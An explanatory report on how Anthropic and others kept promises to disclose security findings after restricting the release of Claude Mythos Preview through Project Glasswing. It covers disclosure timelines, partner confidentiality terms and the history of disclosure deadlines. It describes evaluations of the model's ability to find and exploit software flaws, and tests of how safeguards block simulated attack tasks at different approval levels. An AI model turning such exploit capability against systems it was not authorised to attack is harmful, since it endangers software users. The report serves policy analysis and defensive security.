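# AI developers' promises to publish security findings after restricted releases, and how they have been kept

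## What does a developer promise when it holds back a model for security reasons?

In a restricted release, a developer gives a new AI model only to chosen users because it judges general access too risky. Several developers did this in 2026 for security reasons, because their newest models had become very good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. The public has to trust much of what a developer says about such a model. Most people cannot try it, and they cannot see most of what it found, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. So the developer makes promises about what it will tell people later, and when.

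The main case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model from the American company Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available and would instead give it to members of Project Glasswing, a new programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

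### The life of a flaw

Pixread, an invented example, is a small open-source library that opens image files for thousands of other programs. Two volunteers are its maintainers, the people responsible for the software. Fifteen years ago, somebody wrote a line of code that uses the image width given in the file without checking it. If that width is false, the library writes past the end of the memory it set aside, so a carefully built image can crash the program that opens it, or perhaps let an attacker take the program over. A mistake that an attacker could use to do harm is called a vulnerability, or flaw. A flaw is a zero-day if the software's makers do not know about it when someone finds it.

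Now an AI developer uses its model to look for vulnerabilities in Pixread. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran this kind of search. Staff put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in a paragraph of plain English, to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold an interesting bug. Files that parse raw data from the internet rank high, so Pixread's would be searched early. Copies of the model then took a file each, read the code, guessed at a weakness and ran the program to test the guess. Each copy produced either nothing or a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem. Such a report is a candidate finding, meaning a possible flaw that nobody has checked. The developer now knows of a possible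 flaw in Pixread, but the program's users are still as exposed as they were before the search.

Anthropic engages six outside security firms to reproduce candidate flaws and confirm that they are real, rate their severity and write the reports that go to maintainers. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard showed a true positive rate of 94.2%, meaning that the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed (Anthropic, 2026). This rate overstates the share of findings that are new and useful, because it includes real bugs that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The firms had reviewed about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates by that date.

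Maintainers cannot repair flaws they haven't been told about, and in June the security firm VulnCheck asked how many of the flaws in that queue attackers would discover and use before Anthropic got to them. But sending reports without checking them would burden the volunteers who maintain the software. When Anthropic posted its first progress update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers were already facing a deluge of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some had asked the company to send even its checked reports more slowly.

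Once a firm has confirmed the Pixread flaw, the developer writes privately to the two maintainers, and the flaw is now *reported*. Reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after a patch or a deadline is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body, has been arranging such disclosures since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that flaws are kept secret at first because knowledge of a flaw can help attackers when the people running the software have no way to fix it. The report opens the disclosure window, the time between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, and users are still exposed. The maintainers get a head start and sometimes a suggested repair, but they also get a job they did not ask for, with a deadline.

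The maintainers then write, test and release a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. For the serious bugs that Mythos Preview found, this took two weeks on average, according to Anthropic's May update. Pixread users who install the new version at once are safe from this flaw. But the patch is public and shows where the flaw is (Carlini and colleagues call it "a roadmap to the bug"), so users who haven't updated may be worse off than before.

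A description of a repaired flaw can make the repair easy to find. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, started from Anthropic's description of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On the day of the announcement, he found a one-line notice on the project's list of corrections and traced it to the new lines in the public code. An attacker who finds the repair still needs an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Building one from a patch used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model picked 40 that looked usable, and more than half of its attempts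 to write an exploit for them succeeded. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in later tests the model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in Windows.

The period between a patch's release and its installation is dangerous, and outsiders can see little of it. Thousands of other programs include Pixread, and the maker of each must adopt the new version and release an update before its users are safe. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the software's maintainers release a fix, with a note warning that the fix may not be widely installed.

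Publication is the last step. A flaw is *published* when the public has enough detail to identify it and the software it affects. The details usually appear in a CVE record, which is an entry in the public international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or in a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), a notice issued through the code-hosting site GitHub. Publication shows administrators who ignored the update why it matters, helps other programmers look for the same mistake in their own code, and gives outsiders something to check the developer's claims against. Attackers can also read the details, which puts people who have not updated at risk, so a short notice may go out with the patch and the full technical account later. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will generally wait 30 days after a patch before giving full details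 of flaws it reports from January 2027, and 45 days for flaws it reports earlier.

Real cases are less orderly than Pixread's. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* puts public awareness before deployment, which makes sense because people rarely hurry to install an update they haven't heard of. CERT/CC notes elsewhere that the phases can occur out of order or recur. Some maintainers ship a fix without announcing it, which leaves the flaw patched but unpublished. Sometimes the deadline passes without a patch, and the finder publishes the flaw while users have nothing to install.

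### Reported and published

Much of the confusion about AI-found flaws comes from the word "disclosed". Anthropic's dashboard listed 5,087 vulnerabilities as "disclosed" by 2 November 2026. This is the number Anthropic had reported to maintainers, though a newcomer could easily take it for the number made public.

The dashboard shows the public more about a flaw as disclosure progresses. Before a flaw is reported, the dashboard shows a date and a hash commitment, which is a digital fingerprint of a secret document that anyone can use to check the document once it is revealed. After the report, it adds the severity ratings and the discovery date. The project's name and the type of bug stay hidden until the disclosure window closes, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Other bugs are at an even earlier stage. Anthropic or its contractors have confirmed that these are real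 but have not yet reported them to anyone because they lack the capacity.

### Why limit access at all

Everything in the Pixread story could also have happened if a human had found the bug. The argument for holding a model back starts from the heavy overlap between the skills of finding flaws and exploiting them. To find the Pixread bug, a model must read the code closely, work out what input would break it, then run the program and watch what happens. An attacker does the same work, then goes on to exploit the bug. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in these skills, which came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

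Exploits also have a legitimate use in distinguishing serious flaws from trivial ones. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. A person reading the code might have dismissed the flaw as harmless because a standard protection should have blocked any attack, but the working exploit showed that the protection did not cover that code. A developer that removed the model's ability to write exploits would lose this check.

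In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model and already on sale, did so twice in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits as one of the primary reasons for its restricted release.

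Not everyone accepted the reasoning. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His objection has some force, since Carlini and colleagues themselves report that Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. But the case for restriction rests more on exploiting vulnerabilities, where the gap was very wide by Anthropic's own measurement. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he still thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

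Holding back a model gives defenders only a short head start. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model (the files needed to run it) for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Competitors also limit how long a head start lasts. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent models whose weights anyone can download performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven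 months earlier. A head start of a few months is useful only if defenders spend it fixing vulnerabilities, and outsiders can't judge whether they did unless somebody reports the results.

### Four promises

A promise to share security findings can mean four different things.

The most basic promise is to report each flaw to the maintainer of the affected software. Anthropic makes this promise in its disclosure policy, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits that company to do the same for flaws it discovers in other people's software. The promise benefits maintainers and, through them, users. It is hard for anyone else to verify because the reports are private. The timing can also be loose. Anthropic aims to notify maintainers "as soon as possible" but also to send no more reports than they can absorb, so it could have a long queue of unreported flaws without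 breaking its promise.

When a developer promises to publish each flaw's details by a deadline, it makes that promise to everyone who runs or studies the software. Anthropic's standard deadline has been 90 days after a flaw is reported, and both Anthropic and Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, are moving towards 30. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports Google's move. Anyone can check whether the developer has met its deadline, at least for flaws whose reporting date is known.

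A developer may also promise to publish a general account of lessons by a set date, such as the 90-day report for Glasswing. Such an account need not identify any specific flaw. Anthropic's May update consisted largely of totals, examples and advice, such as urging software makers to release security fixes faster. The company withheld the details of most of its partners' findings.

A developer may also promise evidence about the model itself, normally in a system card, which is a published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the system card for Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages and was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling commercially. A system card lets readers examine the claim that the model is dangerous enough to hold back, but it does not help Pixread's maintainers.

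A developer can keep any one of these promises while breaking another. It could write to the Pixread maintainers on the first day and never publish anything. In a similar case, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), a notice of 16 November, that some serious flaws it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, past its own deadline for publishing them. A developer could also publish every flaw on time but never explain how often its model was wrong or what defenders should change.

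Keeping one promise can also make another harder to keep. If a developer reports flaws faster than Pixread's two volunteers can write patches, it does better on reporting, but the publication deadline arrives while Pixread's users are still unprotected. Each promise therefore has to be judged separately. Schneier objected in June that Anthropic refused to release details and was in effect asking people to "trust us". That complaint was about the flaws, so even a very long system card could not have answered it.

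## What did Anthropic promise for Project Glasswing, and did it deliver on time?

Anthropic set out what it would publish about Glasswing in the announcement of 7 April 2026, and it gave a date for only one item. Anthropic made five promises there:

- Within 90 days, it would report publicly on "what we've learned", and on the "vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed".
- For many flaws it had so far published only a hash commitment. It would reveal the specifics "after a fix is in place".
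- It would share "as much as we can" so that other organisations could apply the lessons.
- Partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able".
- It would work with leading security organisations on practical recommendations for how security practice should change. These would "potentially" cover seven topics, among them disclosure, software updates and standards for regulated industries.

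Anthropic published some details the same day, including technical accounts of a few flaws that maintainers had already patched. Its announcement also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

### What the qualifiers leave open

The report was due by 6 July, when the 90 days ended, but Anthropic set no minimum content for it. The commitment to share lessons is the firmest part because the promise has no exception for them, though a page of general advice would count. The phrase "that can be disclosed" is much looser. Details of a flaw might have to stay secret because no patch exists, because few users have installed the patch, or because a partner does not want to talk about it. Anthropic gave no criteria for these cases and named no outsider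 to judge them, so it decides what to disclose.

The word "after" in the promise about hashed flaws sets an earliest date for publication but no latest date. "In place" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the maintainer has released the fix or that most users have installed it.

It is hard to see how Anthropic could break the other promises. Outsiders cannot see what partners tell each other, and Anthropic made that promise on behalf of companies it does not control. The promise of recommendations has no deadline, and one short guide written with a couple of security bodies would satisfy its wording.

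Some of this looseness was necessary. Under Anthropic's 90-day policy, a flaw reported in May could properly still be secret in July, so a firm promise to publish everything by 6 July would have put users at risk. But Anthropic could have set a date for the recommendations, because advice on how to sort bug reports or ship updates exposes no particular flaw. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave exact figures for its funding: $2.5 million for two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation.

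### The partners' confidentiality terms

In May the public learned that the programme's original terms had also limited disclosure. They had required partners to keep their findings within the programme, according to the business news site Quartz, which drew on reporting by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal. The April announcement did not mention these terms, although its phrase "to the extent they're able" may allude to them.

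Anthropic said that partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, citing Reuters, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement), but that the protections "were built into agreements partners signed". The distinction makes little difference to partners who had to keep quiet under those agreements.

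The worry about findings is a strong reason for secrecy while a flaw has no patch. The fear of becoming a target is a weaker reason for the launch partners, whom Anthropic named on the first day, than for the 40 or so other organisations that the announcement left unnamed.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, or from coordinating defences against them. Under strict terms, a bank in the programme that found a flaw in its software might have had to withhold the warning from hundreds of smaller banks outside the programme that ran the same software. Critics had similarly complained that restricting the findings would leave smaller organisations worse off. Gottheimer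 also urged Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, to let their partners speak.

According to Quartz, the letter went out on a Monday, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the revised terms the week before. So the letter did not start the change, though Quartz also describes wider pressure from lawmakers and others. The new terms let partners say that they belong to Glasswing. Partners may also share findings, tools, best practices and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, but they must still follow the usual conventions of coordinated disclosure.

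This did loosen the restrictions, but it allowed partners to share findings without requiring them to, so each one decides what to share. Some had already started. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks publicly credited Mythos with finding more flaws than their usual methods would have, and large American banks passed findings to community and regional banks that had no access of their own.

The evidence that partners kept the narrower promise, to share with each other, comes from Anthropic itself. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), posted on 2 June, the company wrote that every member had begun sharing information and best practices with other partners within the first weeks. The post gives no examples of what they shared, so outsiders can't check the claim from the post.

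The revision also affects how to read the 90-day report, because from mid-May the contracts no longer stopped willing partners from having their results published. If partners' results were still missing on 6 July, the reason had to be user safety, a partner's reluctance, or Anthropic's choice.

### What came out on 22 May

Anthropic published its first progress update on the 45th day, halfway through the period, with the first combined results from the partners. About 50 of them had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

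A few partners' results came with more detail. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The model also helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls.

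Mozilla's number is the most useful of these because it covers flaws fixed as well as flaws found and comes with a comparison. But the comparison is between two versions of the browser, and the update leaves out how much effort Mozilla put into each search, so some of the tenfold difference could come from looking harder. Anthropic had promised to report fixed flaws, but for the partners as a whole it gave a total only for flaws found.

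The update offered only indirect signs of partners' progress on repairs. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expected its patch counts to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These partners were certainly repairing software. But a company that finds ten times as many flaws and ships five times as many patches has a growing backlog, and readers cannot tell from the update whether that was happening.

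The 10,000 figure also depends on who rated the severity, which Anthropic did not state for the partners' flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the project's open-source flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The gap is a reason for caution about the "critical" label, though it may differ for the partners, since companies rating bugs in their own products may be stricter or more lenient than volunteers.

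The update did deliver lessons, chiefly that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. In the open-source work, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Besides calling for faster security fixes, Anthropic advised software makers to press users of outdated versions to update. It advised network defenders to test and install patches faster, and to rely on measures that work even when a patch is late, such as multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. It conceded that the advice "is not new".

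Anthropic's offer to share the partners' working tools was more original. Qualifying customers' security teams could request them. The tools included saved instructions written by partners; a program that has Claude map a codebase, search it in parallel and sort the results; and a program that identifies which parts an attacker would target first. A security team can learn more from these than from general advice. But Anthropic had promised in April to help "the whole industry", and tools limited to approved customers reach only part of it.

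Anthropic postponed a full account of its partners' findings and promised "much more detail" once the patches "are widely deployed". This settled on a slower meaning of "can be disclosed" for the partners' flaws, with publication waiting until the patches were widely installed. It also replaced a dated promise with an undated one, since nobody announces when a patch has become widely deployed.

### Did the update count as the 90-day report?

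There is no sign of a separate report between the May update and 6 July. One may have been missed, since Anthropic publishes on several sites and could have used an unexpected title, but its later posts do not point to one. The June expansion post cites the 10,000 flaws from the May update and does not mention a forthcoming report. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which looks back on Glasswing from 21 August, does not mention a report either. In October, Anthropic added an access notice at the top of the original announcement but left the 90-day sentence unchanged.

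The public list of individual flaws, which Anthropic calls its ledger, did not fill the gap because it was more than six weeks old by 6 July. Anthropic published it on 22 May, and Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who has followed the project since its launch, found no updates until about the start of September.

Whether Anthropic kept its promise therefore depends on whether the May update was the promised report. Anthropic titled it "An initial update" and never called it the promised report. The only 90-day period it discusses is the one maintainers get for patching. Schneier called it a "status report".

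On the wording alone, Anthropic has a good case that it kept its promise. In April it promised to report "within" 90 days, and it published an update on day 45. The update described lessons and named some fixed flaws and some improvements. The promise did not require Anthropic to wait until day 90 or to use a particular title.

The case against Anthropic is that a reader of the April promise could reasonably have expected an account of roughly three months' work. The partner results in the update cover about one month, and the company said a more detailed account was still to come. This was not a breach, because Anthropic met the deadline with an interim report, but that report said little about which vulnerabilities in the partners' software had been fixed.

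### The 129,000 flaws

Anthropic gave a fuller count of the partners' work on 6 October, day 182, when it widened access to its models for security work. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the company credited Glasswing with finding at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, had so far been rated high or critical.

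The number covers nearly the same months that the 90-day report was meant to cover. It therefore resembles what a full report in July might have contained, but it was published three months after that report was due.

Anthropic explained that the data came from a survey of only some of the partners, called the result a likely undercount, and expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher". An undercount is plausible, because partners that did not answer surely found something. The multiplier is harder to accept. It would hold if those partners found flaws at about the same rate as the ones that replied, but companies with impressive results have more reason to fill in a survey. Companies may also have defined "verified" differently.

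Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June. If the factor of five reflects the share that answered, about 40 replied, and they averaged over 3,000 verified flaws each. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs by 22 May, so a large company could find over 3,000 in four months, but it would be surprising if a water utility did.

The bigger weakness is that this, too, counts only flaws found. The Hacker News doesn't report how many of the 129,000 the partners had repaired, and outsiders can't work it out. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that only the open-source part of the programme can be measured from outside, because flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch never appear in Anthropic's ledger. By Anthropic's own figures, the partners account for more than 95% of all verified flaws, and the public has only a survey total and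 a handful of examples for those.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) published its most candid lesson while announcing a new programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software. It wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This lesson, which readers did not have in July, is more useful than the totals because it concerns whether people are safer.

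### Revealing the hashed flaws

Anthropic has at least partly kept its promise to reveal flaws that it first published only as hashes. It has begun to do so in its ledger, which had 217 findings marked as fixed on 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic kept the promise promptly. Each revealed entry has a date when it supposedly became public, but Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches. Garrity found in September that the stated dates did not match the days the entries actually appeared. To learn how long Anthropic waited after a fix, an outsider would have to save copies of the ledger and compare them.

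The ledger also had 18 revealed flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them to the maintainer. These few cases expose a gap in the April wording, because Anthropic has to notice a fix before it can reveal the flaw. It admitted in May that when maintainers patch without a public notice, it relies on Claude to search for the change.

### The recommendations and the wolfSSL analysis

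The joint recommendations had no deadline, so they cannot be late. As of 2 June, Anthropic was still "working on sharing ideas and best practices" for one of the seven topics from April, reporting flaws to open-source maintainers. It was also discussing with third parties how to review and patch open-source flaws on a much larger scale.

Anthropic and others did take some related steps. In its May update, Anthropic gave its own advice and announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process bug reports. Cisco released the specification of a system like the one it uses to evaluate flaws, so that other defenders could build their own. By August, Anthropic was also supporting Akrites and Gold Eagle, two joint efforts to fix vulnerabilities. None of this is the set of recommendations that Anthropic said it would write with leading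 security organisations. Neither the June post nor the August one mentions a finished set, and it is unclear whether one has appeared elsewhere.

In the May update, Anthropic added a smaller promise, to publish its full technical analysis of a flaw in wolfSSL "in the coming weeks". Mythos Preview had found the flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections for billions of devices, and had built an exploit that forges certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker with a forged certificate could host a fake bank site that looked genuine. The flaw already had a patch and a CVE record, CVE-2026-5194.

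Anthropic did not mention the analysis again in its June or August posts about Glasswing. That is only weak evidence that the analysis wasn't published, because Anthropic usually puts such technical work on the blog of its Frontier Red Team, the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The promise is still worth following up. It concerns one named flaw, the patch already exists, and anyone can look for the document, so none of the April qualifiers would justify a long delay.

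### How the restriction ended

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, the length of which depends on when other people received similar models. Anthropic widened access in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to a Mythos-class model | Patching of open-source flaws, as last published |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | 75 of 530 serious reported flaws patched, on 22 May |
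| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5, with security work blocked | No newer ledger entries |
| 1 July | The public again, after a suspension | No newer ledger entries |
| 21 August | Claude Enterprise customers, for scans of their own code | No newer ledger entries |
| 6 October | Vetted users on paid plans | 202 findings marked fixed, in early September |

The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries, and many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the same post, dated 2 June, it wrote that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer "have yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model "that we've made safe for general use". Work on the safeguards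 had presumably been under way for months, but anyone who planned their patching around the 2 June statement had seven days' notice. Axios pointed out that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

In mid-June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 1 July, five days before the 90-day deadline, that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. The dispute took up much of the final three weeks and may have hindered a fuller report, though this is only a guess.

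The safeguards on Fable 5 kept the public from using the ability that had worried Anthropic in April. In August, Anthropic widened access to the useful part of that ability by letting enterprise customers have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers could not give the model instructions directly. Anthropic reasoned that direct access is the most dangerous because a malicious user can steer the model, and that someone who receives only a patch can do much less harm.

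The October step ended Glasswing as a separate route to the model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals, all including the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing's members moved to the least restricted level. Individuals can apply as well as companies. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that the programme is open to all paid plans, subject to approval. In April the company had suggested that an independent body might be the best home for such work in the medium term, but six months later the members were in a programme that Anthropic runs itself.

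The Hacker News described a test that shows roughly what approval unlocks, using 50 simulated attack tasks and Claude Opus 5.5, a model that is also on general sale. Without approval, the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt. At the lowest level of approval, for defensive work, they stopped 46. At the middle level, for authorised attacks on a client's systems, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. Preventing misuse by users at the middle level now depends on Anthropic's vetting of applicants.

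Patching had not caught up by then. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), posted two days after the new levels opened, reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the company's more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Most therefore had not been checked by a person when many more people became eligible to use a Mythos-class model.

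Delaying the release of Mythos further would also have had drawbacks. Companies that scan their own code can fix it without going through volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product, Claude Security, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed that speed largely to customers fixing their own code. In June, the company also expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. If that was right, holding Mythos back until maintainers had cleared the queue would have kept it from these defenders while attackers came closer to having something similar.

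## How soon should the details of a flaw be published?

Fixed deadlines are a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately, which alerts attackers as well as users before anyone has a patch, and waiting until the maintainer is ready, which may take years. Anthropic started with the usual 90 days and in January 2027 will cut this to 30 for serious flaws, because it thinks AI has made long secrecy unsafe.

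### Where the deadlines came from

*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted to the security mailing list Bugtraq, set a fixed deadline. From 9 October that year, CERT/CC would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish earlier or later in some cases, for instance if attackers were already using a flaw or if the repair required changing an established standard. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits.

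CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* responds both to people who wanted silence until a fix was ready and to people who wanted faster publication. It argues that silence fails because people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they must go public themselves to force vendors (the companies that make software) to act. It also argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter deadline "won't realistically help the problem".

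For over a decade, Google's researchers let each vendor choose when a flaw's details would be published, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero therefore gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and published the details at the deadline even if there was no patch. By May 2026, Anthropic was calling 90 days the software industry's longstanding convention.

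For most of its history Project Zero kept the 90 days and changed the rules around them:

- In February 2015 it added a grace period of 14 days for vendors whose patch was nearly ready. In one earlier case, a vendor's monthly release had fallen two days after the deadline.
- In 2020, as Willis (2020) set out, it began to publish on day 90 by default even if the patch came earlier. One aim was to get more users to install patches. A patch on day 20 now gave them 70 days to do so before the details appeared.
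- In 2021 it moved to the rule in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. If the vendor meets the deadline, details appear 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77, and one on day 83 to publication on day 113. If there is no patch by day 90, and none due within the grace period, Project Zero publishes that day. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* described the extra 30 days as a cushion for businesses that need time to install patches.

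In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a Project Zero trial to address an earlier delay, which he calls the upstream patch gap. In the Pixread example, this is the time other programs' makers take to adopt the library's patch. Within about a week of each report, Project Zero announces which vendor or project received it, which product has the flaw, and when the 90 days run out, but gives no technical details. The makers of dependent programs then know that a patch is probably coming. Anthropic's dashboard gives them no such warning because it hides a project's name until the disclosure window closes.

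Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". Any complex program has vulnerabilities, so attackers learn little from the news that somebody found one. He wrote this before models could search a large codebase cheaply, and an attacker with such a model could now use the list to decide where to look. But the gain is probably small, since most of the listed products, such as Apple's image software and the Linux kernel, were already obvious targets.

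### Do deadlines bring patches sooner?

Vendors usually meet Project Zero's deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, the team handled 1,927 flaws under the 90-day rule with the grace period available. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and Project Zero published 60 without a patch. Google Project Zero reports a success rate of 96.9%, though the rate is 84.5% without the grace period. The team made outright exceptions in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

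The team's older figures need more care. Google (2015) reported in February that vendors had fixed 95% of one recent group of flaws on time, compared with 85% of all fixed flaws. But the recent group contained only flaws that Google had reported since October 2014 and vendors had already fixed, so it could not yet include the slowest repairs. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws from 2019 to 2021, of which vendors fixed 351 and declined to fix 14. He warned that the samples were small and that the researchers' choice of targets could affect the results.

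These rates show that vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but it is harder to show that the deadline made them faster. Google cites slow repairs in the years before it set deadlines, one vendor that became 40% faster over seven years, and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates. It does not compare them with vendors that faced no deadline, and the whole industry may have sped up over the same years. Google also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized Project Zero's reports over reports without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that others reported.

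*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Hao, 2008) presents an economic model in which a social planner, such as CERT/CC, decides how long a flaw stays secret and a vendor decides when to release its patch. In the model, the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The planner does best to shorten the secret period, and sometimes the vendor then releases its patch on the day the flaw is published. A longer secret period does not always produce a better patch.

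The paper also considers workarounds, such as switching off a faulty feature. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the planner can shorten the period further. But workarounds can also raise the total cost, because users who have one can make things worse for those who do not.

The model depends on a vendor that could work faster if it wanted to. That describes a large company fairly well, but perhaps not Pixread's two volunteers. If they are already working as fast as they can, the threat of publication won't produce a patch any sooner.

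Data on real patches are hard to interpret. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that, besides publication, the time to a patch depends on whether other vendors share the flaw, including vendors in different markets. In American data from 2001 to 2003, vendors took longer to patch published flaws than flaws known only to them. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) suggests this is because finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that patches took about 35% longer when a flaw stayed private. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones.

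This result is weak evidence that publication speeds up repairs least where speed matters most. The model accounts for little of the variation in patch times, and a revised version put the average at 63%. The direction of the effect is also in doubt. A positive coefficient in this kind of model ordinarily means that patches arrive sooner, and the blog gives private reports a positive coefficient. Either the variable is mislabeled or the conclusion is backwards.

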